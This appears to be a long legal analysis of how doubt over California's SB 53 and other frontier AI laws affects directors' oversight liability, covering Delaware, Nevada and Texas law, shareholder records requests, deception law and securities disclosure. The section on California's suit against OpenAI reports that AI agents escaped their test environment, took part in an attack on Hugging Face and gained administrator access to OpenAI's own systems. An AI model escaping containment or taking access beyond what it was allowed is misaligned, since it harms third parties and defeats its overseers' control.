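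Bad faith depends on what the directors knew and intended at the time. This usually protects them, because a judge cannot treat a disaster as proof that they ignored the risk. But a lucky outcome doesn't excuse them. If directors vote in January to ignore SB 53 and Congress preempts it in June, they still knew in January that it bound the company. Directors who honestly relied on an injunction did not act in bad faith just because an appeals court later reversed it.

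### Harm to the company and later invalidation

An oversight claim seeks money for the company, so the stockholder must show that the company lost money. How a law is displaced or struck down greatly affects the claim. If Congress displaces SB 53 from a certain date, earlier violations remain violations, and the directors may still be liable for the resulting losses. If a court holds a duty unconstitutional, the company never owed it, so California could not collect a penalty and the stockholder could no longer show a violation of positive law.

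Other losses may remain. For example, the developer whose security staff stopped the checks its framework promised might lose $2 billion from the theft of its model weights. If a court later invalidated the framework duty, the company would still have that loss, but the stockholder would have to argue that the directors ignored a business risk, the argument that failed in *SolarWinds*.

A stockholder could reply that *Disney* defines bad faith partly as an *intent* to violate positive law, so directors who thought they were breaking a valid law were disloyal even if the law turned out to be void. This argument has some logic, but the damages would probably be small. The strongest claim would be for what the company spent on lawyers and investigators, which it would have avoided by complying.

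Damages are also small when the only violation is missing paperwork. Four missed quarterly summaries would cost at most $4 million in penalties, if each counts as one violation. Few lawyers would take on a difficult Delaware case for that amount, so a serious claim is likely only after an accident, a theft or a collapse in the share price.

### Three views of what uncertainty changes

Nobody seems to have argued at length about how doubt over SB 53's survival affects oversight liability, so support for each view comes mostly from other areas of law.

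One view is that the duty stays the same until something displaces the law. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a federal law against bribing foreign officials, for 180 days. Clark, Quigley and Moore's *Takeaways from the Pause on Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* took this view, saying that the pause "does not affect directors' oversight responsibilities". The government has five years to bring most such cases, it noted, so a later administration could prosecute what companies did during the pause. Hughes Hubbard's *Navigating the Pause* (2025) likewise advised companies not to let employees act on guesses about what the government won't prosecute. The department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines.

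A dispute over TikTok is an even closer parallel. In 2024, Congress barred app stores from distributing TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner gave up control of the American operation. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Google removed TikTok from its app store when the ban took effect and restored it in February 2025. An Alphabet stockholder asked for company records to investigate whether Alphabet was breaking the law. The company refused, and he sued in Delaware on June 10, 2025 (Perera, *Alphabet Investor Sues Company For TikTok Docs*, 2025; see also Mealey's, *Stockholder Of Google Parent Sues Over Denial Of Demand To Inspect Records*, 2025). In March 2026, two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta went to a federal appeals court to challenge the administration's handling of the law (Civil Rights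 Litigation Clearinghouse, *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*).

These suits don't establish that Alphabet's directors did anything wrong, but they show that stockholders may sue over a company's noncompliance with a law the government has chosen not to enforce. A developer that ignored SB 53 would be in a worse position than Alphabet, because the officials who could punish Alphabet had said they would not, whereas the federal officials who dislike SB 53 don't decide whether California enforces it. Neither example involves a law that a court might soon find invalid, so both are better evidence about the effects of political hostility to a law than about the effects of a constitutional challenge.

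Uncertainty leaves monitoring methods and budgets to the directors' business judgment, but a board may not reduce its monitoring to nothing or decide that a known violation doesn't matter because the law is unpopular in Washington. In *TransUnion*, Vice Chancellor Will distinguished obvious and material legal violations from business matters on which judges defer to directors. Stanford Law School comes closest to the view that uncertainty leaves the intensity of monitoring to business judgment. It stresses deference to a board's choice of system, although it does not apply the point to preemption.

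Skeptics could say that this uncertainty matters little because oversight claims would rarely succeed even if the state laws were secure. The *Caremark* opinion called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and Akin also stresses how demanding the standard is. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2021) describes a case in which Alphabet stockholders alleged that the directors knew YouTube was violating a federal children's privacy law and did nothing. The court dismissed the whole suit because the allegations did not show that the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

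The skeptics are probably right about most violations of SB 53, but they are less convincing about the disasters it is meant to prevent. The claims that survive tend to involve deaths or very large penalties, as with Massey's mine, the listeria outbreak and AmerisourceBergen's drugs. Boeing's directors settled a suit over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million after a judge let it proceed in 2021. A claim after the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 covers would resemble *Boeing* much more than *TransUnion*.

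These views conflict less than they seem to, because a board's duty can stay the same even if the board has wide discretion over how to perform it and is unlikely to pay damages for performing it badly.

### A proposal to stop reporting

Suppose that in January 2027, the managers of a large frontier developer incorporated in Delaware ask the board to stop all SB 53 reporting. Their lawyer estimates a 40 percent chance that Congress or the courts will displace the law within a year. The table shows how the directors' position changes with the facts.

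| Situation | Does SB 53 bind the company? | Directors' position if reporting stops |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent chance of displacement | Yes, unless it is already invalid | Weak |
| 90 percent, mostly because of Congress | Yes, until Congress acts | Just as weak |
| 90 percent, mostly because of the courts | Probably not, if the lawyer is right | Arguable, but suing first is much safer |
| The company has an injunction covering the duty | Only if the law is valid | Strong while the order lasts |
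| Management stops without telling the board | Yes, unless it is already invalid | Depends on whether the board had a working reporting system |

The board should reject the original proposal. The law will more likely than not survive the year, and even if Congress were certain to displace it, the law would bind the company until then. Assume for simplicity that the entire 40 percent chance of displacement comes from Congress, which is equally likely to act at any point in the year. The company then has a 60 percent chance of being bound for 12 months and a 40 percent chance of being bound for about six, so under the proposal it would break the law for an average of 9.6 months. If the chance of displacement is 90 percent, the average is still 6.6 months.

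The lawyer's estimate also combines the chance that Congress will end the duty later with the chance that the law is already invalid. Only invalidity would mean that the company owes nothing today. If 35 of the 40 percentage points come from Congress, the lawyer sees only about a 5 percent chance that a report due this month is legally unnecessary. The board should ask for the two probabilities separately, and for each duty, because the constitutional case against requiring published risk summaries is much stronger than the case against requiring incident reports.

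A 90 percent chance that Congress will act justifies postponing permanent hires, avoiding long software contracts and preparing to switch to the federal rules. If the 90 percent instead reflects a strong argument that the state law is unconstitutional, the directors could say they honestly believed the company had no duty to comply. But the reasoning in *Cheek* counts against them, and a company with such a strong case should ask a judge for an injunction before it stops reporting.

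An injunction matters more to the analysis than any lawyer's estimate of the chance that the law is preempted. If a judge has barred the attorney general from enforcing the risk-summary duty against this company, the directors can let management withhold the summaries while the order lasts. A stockholder would struggle to show that the directors relied on the order in bad faith. But they would need a plan to resume filing the summaries quickly if the order is lifted, and the company would still have to file every report the order doesn't cover. An order that protects only a competitor would raise the lawyer's estimate but wouldn't protect this company.

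If management stops reporting without telling the board, the directors have not voted to break the law. They should win if they had arranged for regular compliance reports and management falsified them. If they never arranged for any information about SB 53 to reach them, the claim resembles *Marchand*. Stanford Law School says that a board that learned of SB 53 and ignored it has a bad faith problem, but a board whose lawyers never mentioned the law does not. That seems too generous. Directors of a frontier developer could hardly have missed the best-known state law about their business, and a board that knows of a duty can act in bad faith by making no effort to learn whether the company complies.

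The executives who hid the decision would be at greater risk of liability than the directors. The Court of Chancery first held in the *McDonald's* case (2023) that officers also owe an oversight duty, according to Willkie's *2023 Delaware Year End Review* (2024). The court refused to dismiss a claim that the head of human resources had ignored red flags about sexual harassment. Officers also have less protection for careless decisions, because a Delaware charter cannot shield them from damages in a suit on the company's behalf. A general counsel could therefore be liable for a grossly negligent decision to stop filing.

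### Whether the board must follow the preemption fight

*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) advises directors to "stay informed of emerging legislative and enforcement developments". This is good practice, but the oversight duty probably doesn't require directors to follow a bill through Congress. A pending bill is a political and business risk, and a company breaks no law by failing to notice it.

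The board needs a reliable way to learn which duties are in force. The FRONTIER Act could end several state duties and start a federal one, the transparency report, on the same day. A company that overlooked the new federal duty would break the law, whereas continuing to follow an expired state duty would waste some staff time.

Management could add a page to its quarterly compliance report listing each duty, whether it is in force, and any date on which it may change. But a quarterly report can come too late. Companies had three weeks' notice of a revived deadline under the Corporate Transparency Act, for example. The general counsel should therefore tell the directors at once if a new statute passes or a judge issues an order that covers the company, but doesn't need to brief them on every committee hearing.

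### How stockholders can prove what the board knew

Stockholders usually request company records under section 220 of the Delaware Code before suing, because they must plead specific facts without the usual power to demand documents. Delaware narrowed the right to these records in March 2025, and the Court of Chancery explained the new rules that December in *Moran v. Unation*. A stockholder must describe the purpose of the request and the records sought "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, a judge can order it to produce nine categories of formal records.

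The records that a stockholder ordinarily has a right to see include board minutes and materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken by the board", according to the text of the statute published by Counsel Stack. That wording could create a problem for claims based on the safety staff's reports that directors receive under SB 53. If the board reads an alarming report and does nothing, the company could argue that the report had no connection with any board action, so a stockholder has no ordinary right to see it. The stockholder could answer that noting the report at a meeting was an action, but a judge would have to decide.

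Emails and text messages are harder to get. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025), one of whom helped draft the amendments, explain that a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. Suppose a developer's general counsel texted the chief executive in January: "Skip the California filing, Congress will kill it by summer." The text would be strong evidence of bad faith by both officers, but stockholders might never see it. The amendments change less for companies that keep good minutes. Writing about an Amazon case under the old rules, the law firm Morris James noted that stockholders were already unlikely to get more than formal board materials when those existed.

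A company can also use its records to defend itself. The amendments let a judge consider in full any document the company produced, which stops stockholders from quoting it selectively. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) suggests that this could be particularly useful in oversight cases where the parties dispute whether the board had a monitoring system. For example, minutes showing that directors asked about SB 53 each quarter might end a case early.

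Missing minutes are dangerous for directors. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which might well include emails. In *Hughes v. Hu*, the judge also inferred that the committee had not done work that was missing from its records. Having minutes doesn't settle every question about a board's conduct, however. In August 2026, a magistrate found a credible basis to investigate how the board of the software company Dayforce had deliberated over a merger, according to Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes*.

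Stockholders need a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing before they can get records to investigate it. A Tyson Foods stockholder seeking poultry welfare records failed at this step (Rutz, 2026, *Tyson Won't Have To Hand Over Poultry Welfare Records*). SB 53 makes this standard easier to meet by requiring developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports, which outsiders can compare with what the developers did. The Delaware Supreme Court also confirmed in March 2026 that stockholders may rely on sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, on evidence that emerges after their request (A&O Shearman, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*). A detailed news report about skipped safety tests might therefore be enough. If the California attorney general sues first, his complaint could also quote internal messages that stockholders couldn't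 have obtained themselves.

### Developers incorporated in Nevada and Texas

SB 53 applies to large frontier developers wherever they are incorporated, but the law of the state of incorporation governs directors' duties to the company. Most companies near the AI frontier are Delaware corporations, as Stanford Law School notes. The main exception is SpaceX, which reincorporated in Texas in 2024 and bought xAI in 2026.

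| | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes directors liable for damages | Bad faith or other disloyalty, if the charter excuses carelessness | Intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law | For listed companies, fraud, intentional misconduct, acts beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law |
| Must stockholders first ask the board to sue? | Not if the board could not judge the claim impartially | Not if the board could not judge the claim impartially | Yes |
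| Minimum stake to sue for the company | None | None | Up to 3 percent, if a listed company's governing documents require it |
| Minimum stake to inspect records | None | 15 percent, for financial records | 5 percent, or any stake held for six months |

None of these states protects directors who vote to break a law they know is binding. If the board in the example approved the proposal because the law had a 40 percent chance of being displaced, it would risk liability in all three. The states differ mainly in how they treat neglect. In Delaware, directors can act in bad faith by consciously failing to monitor compliance, even if they never learn of a particular violation. In Nevada or Texas, a stockholder would have to show that this failure amounted to intentional misconduct or a knowing violation, so directors would be considerably safer if management never told them about the violation.

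Nevada is also more helpful to directors who sincerely believe a law is invalid. The Nevada Supreme Court held in *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020) that a plaintiff must show the director knew the conduct was wrongful. A director could argue that he saw nothing wrong in disregarding a statute he believed was void. He would have trouble making that argument if he merely doubted the statute's validity.

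In Texas, the ownership threshold may matter more than the definition of misconduct. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 percent threshold equals $30 billion of stock, so only the largest investors could sue, alone or as a group. Texas also generally excludes emails and text messages from the records stockholders may inspect.

A Delaware developer could therefore consider reincorporating elsewhere to reduce its exposure, though it may not escape claims over what its directors did before the move. Tesla, which left Delaware for Texas in 2024, argued that its new bylaws required Texas law even for stockholder suits already pending in Delaware. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, a Delaware judge later disposed of three such suits. If a board moved the company while deciding whether to ignore SB 53, stockholders could also easily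 challenge its motives.

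## Legal obligations that would remain if the state laws fell

If Congress or the courts got rid of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a board's remaining oversight duties would depend mostly on what, if anything, replaced them. A federal statute like the FRONTIER Act would probably strengthen the oversight duty for the largest developers. A moratorium without federal standards would leave in place general laws against deception and public nuisance, securities law and, in OpenAI's case, its promises to two attorneys general. Most of these obligations concern what a company says about safety more than what it does.

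### A federal statute compared with a bare moratorium

The oversight duty covers federal law as much as state law. *Caremark* arose after a health care company paid about $250 million over allegations, mainly under a federal law, that it had illegally paid doctors to refer patients to it. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million after failing to report suspicious transactions, which the federal Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to do. Its directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system. If an AI company failed to report safety incidents under the FRONTIER Act, a court would also ask whether the company had a reasonable reporting system.

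A federal AI statute would not displace the oversight duty. Section 9 limits what states may demand of AI developers, while the oversight duty applies to the directors of every Delaware corporation. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), a Bethlehem Steel stockholder sued the company's directors under a federal ban on corporate campaign spending. The Supreme Court refused to let stockholders sue under the ban and left them to seek relief under state corporate law.

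The FRONTIER Act could make an oversight claim easier to prove. Its auditors and verifiers would put warnings in writing, and directors would struggle to explain why they had never asked to see them. A 90-day suspension of a company's main model could cost far more than any SB 53 fine, so a stockholder would have larger losses to sue over. The act would remove the argument that one state is regulating the whole country, but the First Amendment argument against published risk assessments would remain because the amendment limits Congress too.

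This reasoning is strongest for the largest companies, because some smaller ones would no longer have a framework duty. The Commerce Department might enforce the act weakly, but covered companies would still have to comply.

A moratorium does not replace the state duties with new ones. If it displaced those duties rather than only barring their enforcement, catastrophic AI risk would return to roughly the legal position cybersecurity had in *SolarWinds*. For directors, whether Congress replaces the state duties therefore matters more than which government enforces them. In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

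### How a voluntary framework can still bind a company

A developer no longer bound by SB 53 could take its framework off its website. Many would probably keep theirs posted, partly because customers expect one and European Union rules also call for one. As long as the framework stays up, laws against deception apply to it, even if no statute required the company to publish it.

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 1998 the FTC brought a deception case against GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, alleging that it had shared members' details without permission after promising not to. No general federal law required GeoCities to make that promise. California's unfair competition law also bans "fraudulent" business practices, meaning those likely to deceive the public.

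A published statement can expose a company to legal claims, as it did at SolarWinds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company in 2023, alleging that a security statement on its website, which described good practices on passwords and access to its systems, misled investors. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the fraud claim over the security statement go ahead. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court reached a final decision. Although poor security had not violated any positive law in the Delaware suit, telling investors that the security was good could have done so.

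A claim based on a framework would be harder to win than one based on GeoCities' promise. Companies use words like "may" and "where appropriate", which leave little to prove false. A broken promise about the future is also not necessarily a lie, since the company may have meant it at the time. The strongest claims would involve a false description of current practice, or a promise that a company left on its website after it stopped keeping it.

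The company might also argue that its framework is political speech. California could respond by citing *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In that case, the California Supreme Court treated Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its overseas factories as commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is misleading. A framework describing the safety of a company's own product seems at least as commercial.

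Deception law can also cover promises that SB 53's duty to comply may not. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The coalition calls it a weaker version of the older Preparedness Framework, which remains in effect. The older document provides for stopping development when a model reaches a critical capability and for working with outside evaluators, while the newer one provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". If SB 53 makes OpenAI follow only the newer document, the older promises are enforceable mainly as public statements under deception law.

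For a stockholder, though, deception law is a poor substitute for SB 53. In the earlier example, a developer loses $2 billion when thieves copy its model weights after staff stopped the promised security checks. Stopping those checks violates SB 53, so the loss follows fairly directly from the violation. Deception law prohibits only the false statement, and the thieves would have taken the weights even if the company had been honest. The stockholder could probably recover only what the deception cost, such as penalties, legal fees and lost customers.

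Penalties under California's unfair competition law may exceed SB 53's fines. They are at most $2,500 per violation, but judges can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under that law and the state's false advertising law against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

### California's case against OpenAI

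California is already testing these theories. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, is based on the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also describes other attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

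The deception claim contrasts these events with OpenAI's public statements. According to the state, the company said it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but then failed to follow its own internal policies. A similar theory would apply to a voluntary framework. If California wins, developers will have good reason to treat their safety statements as binding, whatever happens to SB 53.

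Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. His response is a reasonable answer to a claim that OpenAI is unusually careless, but a weaker one to the deception claim, because other companies' difficulties do not make OpenAI's earlier assurances true.

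The title page cites only the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but SB 53 could still figure in the case. The unfair competition law also bans "unlawful" practices, which lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other statutes. If Congress displaced SB 53, the state would lose any argument based on it but could keep its separate claim that OpenAI misled people.

The general laws also offer remedies beyond SB 53's civil penalties. In this suit, the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone.

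The nuisance claim is more ambitious because it does not depend on anything OpenAI said. California law defines a public nuisance broadly, as something that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for that use while knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, partly because it thought nuisance law had been extended too far. OpenAI can argue that the attack mostly hurt one company, while California can point to the other attacks and the danger of worse ones.

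If the nuisance claim succeeds, it will come closer than deception law to regulating the conduct SB 53 covers. It would still be hard to use against directors, because SB 53 gives them a list of duties, while a board may not know that its company is creating a nuisance until a judge rules that it is. After November 2026, OpenAI's directors at least know that the state considers the company's testing a nuisance.

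Fifteen attorneys general, none from a state with a frontier AI law, have also relied on general law. They told OpenAI that its conduct may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company keep its records and stop the testing until it can show the testing is safe. Texas, Florida and Utah signed, so objections to OpenAI's conduct extend beyond states that favor AI regulation. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were already investigating the company in June over user safety, data practices and child protection.

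Four nonprofits went further in November and asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on that law alone. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. But in 2023 the California Supreme Court let organizations count staff time spent countering the practice. The attorney general does not have to show such a loss, so his suit is the more serious threat.

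### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has further obligations because it began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's version of these commitments. A San Francisco court settles disputes under it, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's written consent.

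The most important commitment is in OpenAI's charter, under which directors may consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend all of the company's board meetings but may not be a company director.

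This changes the analysis in *SolarWinds*, where how much to spend on security was a business decision. Suppose OpenAI's directors cut the monitoring of test models to release a product sooner and earn more. If they knew that the charter forbade them to consider that financial gain, a plaintiff could argue that they had disregarded a known duty, without having to show a violation of an AI statute.

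The commitment, however, specifies what directors should consider but not how safe a model must be. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" issue. Stockholders may also be reluctant to enforce a clause that puts their own returns aside. The nonprofit could act, but nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions among its 11 directors include Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI.

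The attorneys general are therefore the most likely to enforce these commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked to delay two model releases. But it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the escaped agents before the Hugging Face attack.

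Anthropic has no comparable agreement with the states, but it too is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law treats this duty as met if directors make an informed, disinterested decision that is not wholly unreasonable. The duty therefore lets directors choose safety over profit but rarely requires them to.

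### Statements to investors

Securities law is a stronger constraint on a company that sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the SEC on October 26, 2026. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue the company and its directors over a materially false or misleading statement in such a filing, without proving bad faith. To avoid liability, directors must show that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement, and a Delaware charter cannot excuse them. Directors could therefore be held liable more easily for a false description of the company's safety program than for failing to oversee the program itself.

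Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In an amended filing in November, it added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund, which quotes the passage against the company. Such disclosures protect a company from one kind of lawsuit but give plaintiffs material for others, and they would make it hard for directors to claim that nobody had told them about the risk.

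The passages on regulation quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) discuss the cost of new rules, including rules that Anthropic supports, but not preemption. Anthropic also warns that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), and does not appear to have published it. When it does, the prospectus would be misleading if its description of legal risks treated SB 53 as no longer in force.

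A general warning also doesn't remove the need to disclose a problem that has already happened. Google found in 2018 that a flaw had exposed users' data on its Google+ social network, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept referring investors to earlier warnings that such problems could occur. A federal appeals court let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer that warns investors its models could escape control should check whether any already have.

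### Which obligations preemption would leave in place

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preserves general state laws. The Act restricts only the states, so it cannot affect federal deception or securities law.

| Source of the obligation | Whom it covers | What the board would oversee | If section 9 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law | Nearly all developers | Whether safety claims to customers are true | Stays |
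| State consumer protection law | Developers doing business in the state | The same | Probably stays |
| Public nuisance law | Anyone whose conduct endangers the public | Dangerous testing or releases | Probably stays |
| Restructuring commitments | OpenAI | Safety decisions made without regard to profit | Probably stay |
| Securities law | Companies raising money from investors | Whether investors get an accurate account | Stays |

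Two Supreme Court cases suggest how arguments over the "probably" rows would go. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers used Maine's general deception law to sue over "light" cigarettes. Federal law barred states from imposing advertising requirements based on smoking and health, but the Court let the suit proceed because it relied on a general duty not to deceive. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), customers sued over changes to a frequent flyer program. Federal law barred states from enforcing any law relating to airline rates, routes or services. The Court held that this blocked the customers' consumer fraud claims but not their contract claims, because the airline had taken on its contractual obligations itself.

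Section 9 is more like the law in *Altria*, since it expressly preserves general laws. *Wolens* helps California defend its enforcement of OpenAI's commitments, which the company, like the airline in that case, accepted voluntarily. The remedies are more vulnerable to preemption than the claims. If a judge used the unfair competition law to make OpenAI hire outside safety auditors, the company could argue that the state was imposing the kind of duty section 9 reserves for federal law. An order to stop making false statements would be much less vulnerable to that argument.

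These obligations would also survive a First Amendment ruling against SB 53 or a moratorium that, like the 2025 one, exempted general laws.

### What nothing else would replace

If SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all fell without a federal replacement, no American law would generally require a developer to write a framework or cover the ten subjects. A company that broke a promise could delete it without publishing its reasons. It would not have to tell a state that a model had deceived its developers if nobody got hurt, or send summaries of the risks of models it uses only in-house. OpenAI has agreed to make senior staff available to California's attorney general every quarter, but other developers have no such arrangement.

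Directors would also lose SB 53's quarterly reports from safety staff if a court struck down the whole statute, though the reports would probably survive section 9. Safety staff would have less legal protection too. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the danger involves no violation of law. With fewer AI laws in force, an engineer who warned the board about a dangerous model would find it harder to show that the general law applied.
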